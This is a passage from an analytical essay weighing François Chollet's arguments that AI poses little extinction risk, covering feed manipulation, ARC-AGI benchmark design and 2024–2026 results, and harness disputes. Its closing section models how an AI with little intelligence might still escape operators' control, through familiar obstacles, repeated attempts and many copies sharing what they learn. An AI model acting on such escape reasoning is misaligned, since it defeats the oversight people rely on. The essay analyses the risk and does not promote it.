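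| June 2024 | Interview with Carroll | AGI does not exist, and would not be a threat by itself | Current systems lack intelligence; intelligence is a tool |
| March 2026 | Online remarks | Smart people are already fairly close to the limit | No explosion |

### The singularity as a belief system

The 2017 essay is about the intelligence explosion, so any comfort it offers about extinction depends on B3. Chollet told Fridman that he "got a lot of flak" for the essay. His theory was that many people see AI less as a branch of computer science than as a belief that the world is heading for an event after which humans become obsolete. The belief becomes part of their identity, he said, so questioning it is almost like telling them that God doesn't exist.

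Fridman asked why imagining the destruction of civilization appeals to people so much. Chollet said it makes a good story, and that most civilizations have had a similar myth, in which the world ends and a new, mostly spiritual order follows. He thought people especially need stories about times too distant to predict.

Chollet may be right about why some believers hold their belief, but that doesn't tell us whether it is true. Anyone can check the steps of Good's and Chalmers's arguments without being attracted to the idea of an apocalypse. The comparison with religion applies equally to hopeful predictions, so a critic could use it against Chollet's own later hopes for Ndea.

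Later in the interview, when Fridman asked about existential threats, Chollet first talked about companies and governments controlling the algorithms that choose what people see. He then asked whether Fridman meant the "singularity narrative", in which robots take over. Fridman said he meant something broader, such as people losing control of algorithms and doing themselves as much harm as a nuclear war would. Chollet agreed that there were "concerning trends" but didn't want to make long-term predictions. He worried that society was handing more and more decisions to algorithms with "very little supervision".

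That answer is far from a denial of existential risk, because someone who thinks nobody can foresee the dangers of the next 50 years has no grounds for ruling out extinction in that time.

### The danger he takes seriously

Chollet's main public warning about AI concerns social media. According to National Herald's *Google staffer's Twitter appeal to not help Facebook's scary AI research*, he posted it on 22 March 2018, during the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. VentureBeat's *Google's François Chollet* quotes his warning that Facebook could become a "totalitarian panopticon" (a panopticon is a prison designed so that guards can watch every inmate). He wrote that the company built detailed psychological profiles of more than two billion people, ran large experiments in manipulating behaviour, and wanted the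 best AI in the world. "Personally, it really scares me," he wrote, and he asked AI researchers not to help Facebook.

Chollet was working at the time for Google, which owns YouTube and also uses algorithms there to recommend videos. According to the magazine Nautilus, he considered Facebook uniquely dangerous because no other company combined an opaque newsfeed with opinion experiments, an election scandal and "morally bankrupt leadership". By 2019 he was describing the problem more generally, and gave YouTube and Twitter as examples of services whose users should control the algorithms.

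Chollet told Fridman that the manipulating system would observe a user's state of mind, predict how the user would react to different posts, and show the post most likely to move the user in the desired direction. It would then observe the result and repeat the process. If the user posts a political opinion, whoever controls the feed can strengthen that opinion by showing the post to people who will like it, or weaken it by showing the post to opponents who will attack it. After being attacked, the user will at least think twice before posting the opinion again, and may eventually give it up. Chollet compared the human mind to a computer program with many vulnerabilities.

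Mind Matters' *AI Social Media Could Totally Manipulate You* (2018) quotes his essay "What worries me about AI", in which he adds that bots could provide the approval or the attacks. An algorithm could also learn which content had changed the minds of people psychologically similar to the user, and show the user the same content. Eventually it might write the most effective message for each person from scratch.

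None of this requires the system to be very persuasive. If a campaign changed the mind of only one user in a thousand, to invent a figure, it would still change the minds of two million people out of two billion users.

Chollet told Fridman that feeds can also do harm when nobody intends to manipulate anyone. The feeds of 2019 were mostly designed to maximize engagement, meaning clicks and reactions. A made-up story can be as surprising and outrageous as its author likes, while a true one is limited by the facts, so people are more likely to click on the made-up one. A feed that promotes whatever people click on will therefore spread falsehoods.

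Mind Matters says Chollet is right to be concerned but compares social media to supermarkets, which use lighting and confusing layouts to make people spend more. It argues that nobody panics about supermarkets because customers can limit their visits or shop elsewhere. The comparison leaves out important differences, since a feed adapts to what works on each person while a supermarket shows everyone the same shelves, and Chollet thinks very few users suspect that anything is wrong. Still, he mostly describes a mechanism, and even a plausible one doesn't show how much people's beliefs actually change.

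His remedy was to let users choose what the algorithm optimizes for. Someone might ask YouTube, for example, to maximize how much they learn about a subject. Chollet didn't want companies to choose for people, even with good intentions, which he called "a very totalitarian mindset". He admitted that his proposal was "probably never going to happen".

### What he said about AGI in 2024

Chollet's first reason for telling Carroll "no" was that AGI did not exist and nothing available at the time would lead to it. He said the field was stuck on an "off ramp" and needed new ideas. This combines premise A2 with a forecast about where existing methods would lead.

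Minutes earlier, Carroll had asked whether an AI could program a smarter AI, which could then program an even smarter one. Chollet replied that a large language model can only combine pieces of code like those it has already seen. He said an average senior software engineer is far better at solving new problems but still can't invent AGI.

He then considered search programs that imitate evolution by generating many candidates, keeping the best and varying them. He thought such a program could find AGI in theory, since evolution produced human intelligence, but that it was a bad idea in practice. People are already good at thinking of what to try next, which takes few resources. Building and testing each idea takes far more, and the program would still have to do that. It would also search only among the kinds of design its programmer had specified, which might not include the right one. As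 evidence he cited neural architecture search, in which software tries out many designs for a neural network. He said that it had used enormous computing power, but that people had invented all the designs that became popular.

This is a better argument than the one from the history of science, because it concerns AI research itself. It also fits the evidence that experiments, rather than ideas, use most of the field's computing power. Its weak point is the assumption that machines are bad at choosing what to try. Anthropic's 2026 figures on Claude's research decisions would undermine that assumption if they hold up outside the company.

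Carroll pointed out that human minds aren't magical, so we should in principle be able to write programs as smart as we are. Chollet replied, "In principle, sure." He thinks AGI is possible but very hard to build.

### Intelligence as a tool

Chollet told Carroll that AGI would not be a threat by itself, even if someone had a promising way to create it. In his interview with Patel the same month, he compared intelligence to a method for finding paths in a strategy game where fog hides part of the map. The destination comes from outside, and intelligence finds the way there as well as the available information allows. Chollet therefore sees no reason why an intelligent system should have its own goals or values. He also compared intelligence to energy, which people can use to generate clean power or to make a bomb. To build something like Skynet, the AI that attacks humanity in the *Terminator*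 films, developers would have to let a machine sense and act without human involvement, give it its own values, and allow it to set its own goals unsupervised. He asked why anyone would want to do that. The usual reply is that developers now build systems that pursue goals. An AI agent takes a task, divides it into steps and carries them out through other software, often with little supervision, because customers want work done without watching over it.

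Chollet also said in that answer that a machine with its own values and full autonomy "already starts being dangerous even before you add intelligence". This affects strand A, because premise A4 is that a system without intelligence can't escape human control. Chollet has apparently never relied on that premise when discussing extinction, and here he comes close to contradicting it by attributing the danger to autonomy.

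### Does the newsfeed fit his other claims?

In 2024 Chollet said that a threatening AI "needs to be deliberately engineered to be threatening". His own newsfeed example suggests otherwise. Engineers gave the feed a goal that Chollet called "fairly innocuous at first", and the feed damaged public debate though no one planned it to.

Chollet could answer that he was talking to Carroll about machines that compete with the human species. A newsfeed doesn't compete with anyone, and the company that runs it can change it or turn it off. This defence is reasonable, but it narrows his claim. A system with no goals of its own may be unlikely to rebel, yet it can still do great harm by pursuing a goal that people specified badly.

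In 2019 he seemed to take that problem more seriously. Fridman asked how hard it would be to build human values into algorithms, and Chollet said it came down to designing the right objective for training them. He expected this to be a growing concern and predicted that "loss function engineer" would become a job title. (A loss function is a formula for how badly a system is doing, and the system is trained to reduce it.) In his conversation with Carroll, he mentioned aligning a machine's values with ours only as something we would need to do if the machine had values of its own.

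The newsfeed also shows that a system can be dangerous without fluid intelligence. It performs the same kind of task billions of times and gets almost immediate feedback on each attempt. These are ideal conditions for what Chollet calls buying skill with data. People's interests change, but the platform keeps collecting new data about them, so the system can keep up without being good at handling the unfamiliar. In the essay that Mind Matters quotes, Chollet says the threat doesn't require "self-aware, superintelligent AI".

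He therefore doesn't accept that current systems are safe just because they have little intelligence. At most, A2 could support the narrower conclusion that they can't cause extinction, and only with a separate argument that wiping out humanity, unlike manipulating it, would require an ability to deal with the unforeseen.

An AI that can manipulate large populations might still be unable to talk its way out of human control. A method that works on one person in a thousand is valuable to someone trying to influence an election, but it is nearly useless against five engineers who can shut the system down. The possibility that a system could gradually persuade the public that it needs no supervision is harder to dismiss, though it goes beyond anything Chollet describes.

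Chollet worries about governments using algorithms to control "the entire population". If a government could make that control permanent, it would count as an existential risk even without extinction, though Chollet doesn't say that it would be permanent. Still, his rejection of the robot takeover doesn't extend to every outcome that people discuss as an existential risk.

### Planning for the unknown

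In May 2023 a group of AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) reported more than 350 signatories, including Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Chollet disagreed with the substance of the statement in his answer to Carroll a year later, though he didn't mention it. He said it was "kind of pointless" to plan for the risks of something completely unknown, and that people would make real progress on handling AGI once they started to have it.

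He has a point that detailed technical safeguards are hard to design for a machine nobody can describe. But governments prepare for pandemics without knowing which virus will cause the next one, by monitoring outbreaks and keeping laboratories ready. They could likewise decide in advance who should inspect a powerful AI system and who may order its developers to stop.

Chollet's two claims are also hard to reconcile, because if AGI is completely unknown, he can't be confident that it will be a harmless tool. In 2019 he had declined to make predictions because of the same ignorance, which is the more natural conclusion.

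Chollet has made comments relevant to regulation without taking a position on any particular law. He told Carroll that it would be "a sad world" if only a fixed set of companies trained models and everyone else consumed them, and that he wanted every software developer to be able to use the technology. A law that allowed only a few licensed companies to train models would conflict with that wish. His 2019 proposal would find support in a law that gave users control over their newsfeeds. That year he also considered it progress that members of Congress were talking about algorithmic bias.

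### What others take from him

Other people have drawn stronger conclusions from Chollet's views than he has. One listener who commented on Carroll's interview with Chollet agreed that AGI doesn't exist, but also called it "just a myth and a chimera". Chollet had spent part of that interview describing a competition meant to help people invent AGI.

*On the Dwarkesh Chollet podcast and the cruxes of scaling*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, mostly sides with Chollet against Patel over whether larger language models will become generally intelligent. Its author doubts that AI poses an overwhelming existential risk, and thinks that models that automated many jobs without becoming generally intelligent would be more likely to cause economic disruption than catastrophe. That judgement is the author's own. The remarks it reports from Chollet concern what language models can learn, and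 someone could accept them all and still fear whatever replaces those models.

The same post defends Chollet against the suspicion that he wants to speed up AI regardless of the consequences. He said in the interview that ARC was meant to accelerate progress towards AGI, and the author takes this to mean correcting the direction of research. But the author adds that anyone looking for a better route to AGI has to face the computer scientist Stuart Russell's question of what happens if we succeed.

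That question has applied more directly to Chollet since he co-founded Ndea. If he still thinks people will learn to handle AGI only once they start to have it, and Ndea succeeds, then much of that learning would begin when his own company was already running the system.

Chollet's view of how far machines could surpass us has also changed. In 2020 he told Fridman that there was probably a hard limit to how intelligent any system could be, but that he didn't think humans were "anywhere near that limit". By March 2026 he thought that smart people were already fairly close to it. The later view is much more reassuring, because a limit on machine intelligence protects us only if it is close to our level. But both remarks are about how intelligent a system can be, so we can't infer from them whether he would still give Carroll the same answer. His first reason for that answer was that no technology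 available in June 2024 would lead to AGI, and that claim has to be checked against the systems developers have built since.

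## Do current systems still lack fluid intelligence?

In June 2024, when Chollet said the field was stuck on an off ramp, the best language models could solve about 5% of the puzzles in his ARC-AGI-1 test. By December, OpenAI's o3 could solve more than 75% of them. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra, also from OpenAI, got an almost perfect score on the third version of the test, which ARC Prize had released less than six months earlier.

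Premise A2 is that current systems have skill but little intelligence. Chollet built the ARC tests to tell the two apart, so their results are a fair test of the premise. But they are hard to interpret because they depend on the software around the model and don't account for what the model learned in training.

### How an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle works

Each puzzle consists of coloured grids of up to 30 by 30 cells. The solver usually sees two to six pairs of grids and must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. It then applies the rule to a new grid and must get every cell right. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) gives typical rules, such as completing a pattern, removing everything except the largest object, or moving objects as if gravity pulled on them. Here is an invented gravity puzzle, in which R is a red cell, G is a grey cell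 and a dot is an empty cell.

```
Pair 1               Pair 2               Test

. R .     . . .      R . .     . . .      . R .
. . .  →  . R .      . . .  →  . . .      . . .  →  ?
G G G     G G G      . . .     R . .      . . .
                     G G G     G G G      . G .

G G G
```

Most people see that the red cell falls until it lands on something, so in the test it should stop in the third row, on top of the raised grey cell. The rule "red moves down one row" fits the first pair but not the second. "Red moves to the row above the bottom one" fits both pairs, but in the test a grey cell already occupies that spot. To choose the right rule, a solver needs little more than the idea of a solid object that falls and comes to rest.

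Chollet calls ideas of this sort core knowledge, a term from developmental psychology. *ARC-AGI-2*, the paper on the second version of the test, lists object persistence, goal-directedness, simple counting, connectedness and symmetry. The puzzles need no language and no facts about the world. Chollet uses the test as a substitute for a formula that nobody can calculate, so he tries to control both priors and experience. He limits the puzzles to core knowledge to give people and machines the same priors. He also makes every puzzle different and shows only a few examples, to limit the experience that could help.

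### What versions 2 and 3 changed

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the grid format, but its puzzles require longer reasoning. A puzzle may combine several rules, or use a shape as a symbol whose meaning the solver has to discover. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people need about 30 seconds for an average version 1 puzzle and about 300 seconds for an average version 2 puzzle.

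ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with 135 small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing happens until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win, so the player has to explore, work out the rules, guess the goal and plan a way to reach it. The first level of each game is easy enough to serve as a tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

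To check that the games differed, the designers used a rough form of Chollet's idea of program length. Two games were probably too similar if one program could solve both and was no more than half as long as two separate solutions combined. The designers published 25 games and kept 110 private, half for testing commercial models and half for ARC Prize's competition. The private games are harder than the public ones and mostly have different rules.

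### How ARC-AGI-3 compares a machine with a person

For each level that a system completes, ARC Prize compares the number of actions it took with a human baseline:

$$\text{level score} = \left(\frac{\text{human actions}}{\text{system's actions}}\right)^2$$

Only moves in the game count as actions, so a system can reason for any length of time between moves without lowering its score. If the baseline is 10 actions and the system takes 20, it scores 25%. If it takes 40, it scores about 6%. Squaring the ratio penalizes a system that tries everything until something works. Official runs also stop once a system has used five times the human number of actions on a level. A system that beats the baseline gets a small bonus, which can't raise its score for the game above the weighted share of levels it has completed.

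Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1 and the fifth a weight of 5. Suppose the baseline is 10 actions on every level, and a system completes the first three levels in 10, 20 and 40 actions but then gets stuck. Its score for the game is

$$\frac{1 \times 1 + 2 \times 0.25 + 3 \times 0.0625}{15} \approx 11\%$$

A system that has completed three of a game's five levels can score 11% on that game. The final score is the average over all the games, so a system that scores 30% overall may have made some progress in far more than 30% of them.

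ARC Prize set the human baseline by paying members of the public to play at a test centre in San Francisco. Ten people tried each game. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that the baseline at launch was the second-best result of the ten. A revision in April 2026 changed it to roughly the median among those who completed the level, and the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 0.25% to 0.50%.

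ARC Prize often says that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tested each game finished it. An ordinary person would probably fail some of them. The human baseline for each level also counts only people who completed that level, so it is harder to meet than average human performance.

### The results

| Test | Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
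| ARC-AGI-1 | 2020 | GPT-3 | about 0% |
| | 2024 | GPT-4o | 5% |
| | December 2024 | o3 | 75.7%, or 87.5% with much more computing power |
| | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | May 2025 | Best model tested | 3.0% |
| | End of 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% |
| | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | over 90% |
| | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% (as rescored in April) |
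| | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% on the standard harness, 99.9% on the provider's |

The Claude Opus 5 scores are from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. The scores for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, are from *OpenAI GPT-5.6* by the newsletter writer Alberto, who called its 7.8% both scandalously good and scandalously bad. Its predecessor had scored 0.43% three months earlier.

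Language models grew enormously between 2020 and 2024 but hardly improved on ARC-AGI-1. During those years, the best results came from programs that people wrote for the test. The winner of the first competition, in 2020, got about 20% by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. Unlike earlier language models, o3 wrote out long chains of reasoning about each puzzle before it answered. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, models that skip this step still did badly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026.

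Chollet was therefore right in 2024 that training ever larger models on more text would not produce fluid intelligence. But he was wrong that the industry was headed in the wrong direction, because the missing idea could be added to language models. OpenAI announced o3, a language model with further training, within six months of his remark.

ARC Prize (2025) attributed much of that year's progress to "refinement loops", in which a system proposes an answer, checks it against the examples and improves it. The company Poetiq put Google's Gemini 3 Pro in such a loop and raised its ARC-AGI-2 score from 31% to 54%. The cost per puzzle rose from 81 cents to about $31.

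Results from very small systems show that a score can mean little by itself. Cognizant's researchers trained a model with 75 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) only on ARC data, and it solved about 76% of the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. That is close to o3's lower score, though o3 faced different puzzles, and Cognizant's model can't do anything else. CompressARC, one of the prize-winning entries of 2025, has only 76,000 parameters and no training before it is given a puzzle, yet it solves 20%. By Chollet's formula, that 20% could indicate more intelligence than a much higher score from a model trained on similar puzzles.

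### What the harness changes

A language model doesn't remember earlier requests by itself, so during a long game other software, called the harness, has to pass it whatever it needs from previous moves. ARC Prize's Standard harness discards the model's reasoning after each move and keeps only the notes the model wrote down. The Provider Adapter harness keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next, and the provider's software shortens the older parts of a long session, a process OpenAI calls compaction.

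OpenAI had complained about the standard set-up in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes running GPT-5.6 Sol with retained reasoning and compaction. The model completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level on the official leaderboard. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* gives the overall result as 38.3%, against 7.8% officially. That is nearly a fivefold increase, but OpenAI's title claims a threefold one, so the two scores may not come from matching runs.

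Chollet replied that harnesses "custom-made to solve the benchmark" are not allowed, but that general settings available to all of a company's customers are acceptable. He was willing to accept less equal comparisons between companies as long as ARC Prize reports the settings and the cost.

On 3 September, about five weeks after OpenAI's post, ARC Prize published results for GPT-6 Astra on both harnesses. According to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored at most 62.7% on the Standard harness, however much reasoning effort it used. On the Provider Adapter, it scored up to 99.9%, and 96.7% even with reasoning effort set to "none". In most of the games it fails on the Standard harness, the problem therefore seems to be Astra's memory, not its ability to work out the rules.

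OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced that the model "saturates" ARC-AGI-3. Critics objected, including in The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* added that rival developers can't use OpenAI's harness. That is true, but the harness settings contain nothing about the games, and any customer can switch them on. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* compares the model's retained reasoning to a person's memory of what they have just tried, which the human testers also had. The 62.7% score without OpenAI's settings is the right one for comparing Astra with other companies' models, but the 99.9% score with them is a better guide to whether Astra can learn an unfamiliar game.

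People who design a harness for particular games can supply much of the intelligence themselves, as a team at Duke University did with one for Claude Opus 4.6. The harness raised the model's score on a variant of one game from 0% to 97.1%, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without it.

Researchers have kept publishing ARC-AGI-3 scores since September, but few are comparable to those in the table. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026), a study of how such software affects scores, used the 25 public games. ARC Prize excludes results on those games from its official leaderboard because the games are easier and developers can study them. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) distinguishes runs like these from ARC Prize's competition, where a system must play hidden games without internet access, on a single graphics processor, within nine hours.

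### Fewer actions than people

Astra also beat the human baseline for efficiency. On the Provider Adapter, at its highest effort setting, it used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected efficiency to keep distinguishing people from machines even after machines could finish the games.

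Astra took notes on the positions of objects, the rules it had found and its plans, in a shorthand it made up as it played. In a separate test, which has no fair human comparison, ARC Prize also let it write and run code. In a maze game, Astra wrote a program to find its way, then one to fight guards, then one to predict where patrols would go, and it checked the predictions against what happened. In Chollet's 2019 scheme, the intelligent system is the one that writes the program that performs the task, and Astra wrote such programs itself.

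Astra was more efficient than a human only in the number of moves it made. The run on which it beat the baseline cost $17,332 for the 55 semi-private games, or about $315 per game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each game they finished. It also says that, at electricity prices, the energy a human brain uses on one game would cost less than a tenth of a cent. Chollet's formula counts information, not money or energy, so these figures don't make Astra less intelligent by his definition.

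### How Chollet's forecasts changed

| Date | What Chollet said | Results at the time |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Language models are a dead end on the way to AGI | 5% on version 1 |
| December 2024 | o3 is a step change in what AI can do | 75.7% and 87.5% on version 1 |
| August 2025 | AGI is about five years away, not ten | 3.0% on version 2 three months earlier |
| February 2026 | AI will saturate version 3 in about a year | Version 3 not yet released |
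| March 2026 | AGI will arrive by the early 2030s | 0.50% on version 3 |
| September 2026 | Progress is about twice as fast as he expected | 62.7% and 99.9% on version 3 |

The February forecast comes from a post by Chollet, which another user quoted under a comment by intenex on Hacker News. Chollet had added that scores would rise fast "if big labs start directly targeting the benchmark". The September remark comes from Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026), which also reports that he brought forward his forecast for AGI.

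These two remarks are consistent, because a test that he expected to last about a year lasted about six months. His AGI forecast changed most in August 2025, when he halved his estimate of the time remaining to five years, or 2030. His March 2026 forecast was nearly the same.

To his credit, Chollet said publicly that he had changed his mind. But on this evidence, he has underestimated AI progress each time. An unbiased forecaster should sometimes overestimate it, so anyone who relies on his judgement that current AI lacks something essential should allow for this habit.

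### Reasons to think A2 is still true

The most important reason comes from Chollet's formula, which divides the difficulty of a task by everything relevant that the system knew or learned. ARC-AGI-3 counts a system's moves to measure what it learns during a game. It doesn't measure what the system already knew about similar games. The formula counts that knowledge as priors and also treats the task as less difficult because of it. In this invented example, a person and two machines learn the same game.

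| | Generalization difficulty | Priors | Experience in the game | Score by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| Machine with no practice at similar games | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 2.7 |
| Machine with a lot of practice at similar games | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.25 |

The two machines play identically, so they get the same score on ARC-AGI-3. By Chollet's definition, though, one is more intelligent than the person and the other is far less intelligent. We would have to know what was in Astra's training data to know which machine it resembles.

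There are signs that developers have trained models for the earlier tests. ARC puzzles reach a model as grids of numbers, each of which stands for a colour. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly referred to green as 3 and magenta as 6 while solving one, although ARC Prize hadn't mentioned ARC or the colours. ARC Prize concluded that the model's training had included a lot of ARC data, though it couldn't tell whether Google had intended this. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer could train for the tests on purpose. A model invents new puzzles in the same style and solves them, a program checks the solutions, and the developer trains the model on the reasoning that worked. A private puzzle may still be quite familiar to a model trained on millions of these.

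The same may have happened with ARC-AGI-3. The Decoder notes that Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after the format was public, and describes tests on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 beat its predecessor, Opus 4.8, by much less on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. In a puzzle with common mechanics, Opus 5 wrote out the hidden rules before its first move. In a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning thinks this pattern is consistent with Opus 5 having been trained on similar games, though he can't tell from his test what data Anthropic used. Working out the rules before the first move does look more like recognition than discovery. But these results are about Opus 5, and Astra scored twice as high on the same harness.

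Astra's mixed results on other benchmarks are weak evidence that it has not become much better at learning in general. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives it 61 points on a broad index of abilities, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol, whose ARC-AGI-3 score was an eighth of Astra's. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports a rise from 162 to 166 on Epoch AI's index and a record in mathematics, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 stayed ahead in software engineering. The evidence is weak because Chollet argues that most benchmarks measure knowledge, so a model could gain a lot of fluid intelligence without its scores on them changing much.

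ARC Prize itself claims less. It calls Astra a "noticeable step-function change", but says that it isn't claiming Astra is AGI, and that it warned when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that saturating the test wouldn't prove a system was AGI. Unlike many real problems, the test's games are deterministic, meaning that the same move in the same situation always has the same result, and closed, meaning that each level has a definite way to win.

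ARC Prize also argued in 2025 that AI reasoning is reliable only where the model already knows enough about the subject and its answers can be checked exactly. A newer OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, seems to have trouble outside those conditions. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger Zvi wrote in November 2026 that it solves extremely hard problems but struggles badly to work out what the user wanted. A user's intention is a good example of a goal that no program can check. The evidence here, though, is only one reviewer's impression and his summary of other people's.

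### Reasons to think A2 has become false

Chollet said in January 2025 that passing ARC-AGI-1 shows some fluid intelligence, and ARC Prize wrote later that year that AI reasoning systems had a "non-zero" amount of it. So the claim that AI systems only retrieve what they have memorized was false by his own standard before ARC-AGI-3 existed. Since then, Astra has learned the rules and goals of dozens of unfamiliar games in fewer moves than people needed. Nobody would say that a person who did that had little fluid intelligence.

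The objection about training has limits too. ARC Prize wrote the private games to differ from the public ones, so practice on the public games shouldn't have been enough. Astra also built up its programs for the maze game step by step as it met guards and patrols, which looks more like learning during the game than recognizing it. Adult testers also have decades of experience with moving objects, and often with video games. ARC Prize tried to avoid resemblances to existing games, but people still bring a general sense of how games work, and a fair use of the formula would count that too.

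*ARC-AGI-3* also defined in advance what would count as beating the test, which was human-level efficiency on first-time play, averaged across all the private games. Astra achieved this on the semi-private half. ARC Prize keeps the other half for its competition, so the condition strictly isn't met yet, but nobody has given a reason to expect Astra to do much worse on those games.

### Does the test change whenever a machine passes it?

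A critic can complain that machines only get another test when they pass an ARC test, even though failing one counts against them. ARC Prize released version 2 three months after o3's result on version 1, and it began work on version 3 before any model had passed version 2. After Astra, it said it was considering how to test recursive self-improvement and open-ended innovation. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* already refers to open-ended innovation as the subject of ARC-AGI-4.

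ARC Prize acknowledges that the target moves. It describes the series as a measure of the "residual gap" between AI and people, so the tests have to change as AI improves. Chollet wrote in December 2024 that AGI will have arrived when it is impossible to create tasks that are easy for regular humans but hard for AI. This is a reasonable standard, and it sets in advance when the series should end. ARC Prize has also changed its rules in ways that helped AI systems, by replacing the second-best human with the median and by reporting results from the providers' harnesses.

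By Chollet's standard, it also matters how long each test lasts. ARC-AGI-1 lasted five years before a model scored above 85%, the threshold for ARC Prize's grand prize. ARC-AGI-2 lasted no more than 16 months, and ARC-AGI-3 lasted less than six months if we accept the provider's harness. If new tests keep lasting only months, the gap that Chollet wants to measure is probably closing.

A test of recursive self-improvement, one of the themes for the next version, wouldn't be easy for regular humans, because most people can't do original AI research. If a model failed it, we could conclude that it can't do what a few experts can, but not that it lacks the ordinary human ability to learn new things. ARC Prize would need a new reason to treat that failure as evidence for A2.

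### How much of A2 is left

Premise A2 was a good description of language models in June 2024. Its strongest form, that AI systems have no fluid intelligence, has been untenable since o3, and Chollet gave it up. ARC scores no longer support the milder form, that they have only a little. Anyone who still holds it has to argue that the scores are misleading, mostly because of what models may have practised in training.

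That argument may be correct. The colour codes and the Witness results are evidence for it, and a comparison using Chollet's full formula could still put people far ahead of Astra. But outsiders can't make that comparison without knowing what Astra was trained on, and for the same reason they can't rule out that it learns some kinds of new task as efficiently as people do. Researchers could learn more by testing Astra on private games unlike those in ARC-AGI-3, as Ning did with Opus 5.

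The remaining claim is that current systems may learn well in small worlds with fixed rules and definite goals, and badly where the rules shift or nobody can say exactly what counts as success. This is plausible, and ARC Prize believes something like it, but it is much narrower than the claim that AI has skill without intelligence. It also leaves unclear which kind of setting a particular task belongs to. A computer network, for example, has fixed rules and gives quick feedback, so it may have more in common with an ARC game than with the open-ended world where Chollet expects machines to fail.

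## Would a skilled system with little intelligence be safe?

Even if Chollet is right about A2, and current systems have a lot of skill but hardly any fluid intelligence, it doesn't follow that they can't escape human control, as A4 claims. His definition of intelligence doesn't measure what a system can do. In the invented card game, Systems A and B played equally well, but A's intelligence score was ten times B's because the score depends on how much preparation a system needed to gain its skill. If the task had been breaking into a hospital's computers, the two systems would have done equal damage.

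A system can become more dangerous while its intelligence score falls. If a developer trains it on millions of practice break-ins, it gets better at breaking in, but its score may go down because Chollet's formula counts that practice against it.

The word "safe" also covers three claims. A system is safe from misuse if people can't use it to do serious harm on purpose. It is safe from accidents if it won't cause serious harm that nobody intended. It is safe from loss of control if its operators can always stop it when it acts against their wishes. A4 concerns only loss of control, but someone who hears that AI "isn't really intelligent" may feel reassured about all three.

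### Why surprises might stop it

The best argument for A3, the premise that a system without intelligence can't cope with the unforeseen, is that people would fight back. If a machine began to act against its operators, they would change passwords, disconnect computers, cut the power and, if that failed, improvise. A system that can only repeat what it has practised might do well until the first unfamiliar move and then be helpless. Something like this happened to OpenAI Five, which beat top players at Dota 2 but soon lost reliably to weaker players who had found its flaws.

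The risk of failure also grows with each unfamiliar obstacle. Suppose an escape involves ten of them, and the system has an even chance of getting past each one. Its chance of getting past all ten is (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.1%. Even with a 90% chance at each obstacle, it would fail about two times in three. So A3 could protect us from a system that often copes with new situations, as long as escaping involves many such obstacles.

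### Fewer surprises and more attempts

Broad training reduces the number of obstacles that are unfamiliar to a system. If operators change a password, for example, the system doesn't know the new one, but people have written a great deal about being locked out of computers. A model trained on such writing might find only three of the ten obstacles unfamiliar. If it gets past the familiar ones and has an even chance at each of the other three, its chance of escape rises from 0.1% to 12.5%. In Chollet's terms, its developers have increased its skill without increasing its intelligence.

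Many copies can also try at once. If they work separately, each has to get past every obstacle alone. If they share what they learn, one copy's success lets the others through, so an obstacle stops the group only if it stops every copy. With ten copies, ten obstacles and a 50% chance for each copy at each obstacle, at least one copy gets past a given obstacle 99.9% of the time, and the group gets past all ten about 99% of the time.

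| Copies | Chance that at least one gets past all ten obstacles |
|---|---|
| One | 0.1% |
| Ten, working separately | 1% |
| 1,200, working separately | 69% |
| Ten, sharing what they learn | 99% |

These figures assume that the copies succeed or fail independently, which overstates the machine's chances. Copies of one model have had the same training and probably fail at the same things. If none of them can get past even one obstacle, the chance of success is zero in every row.

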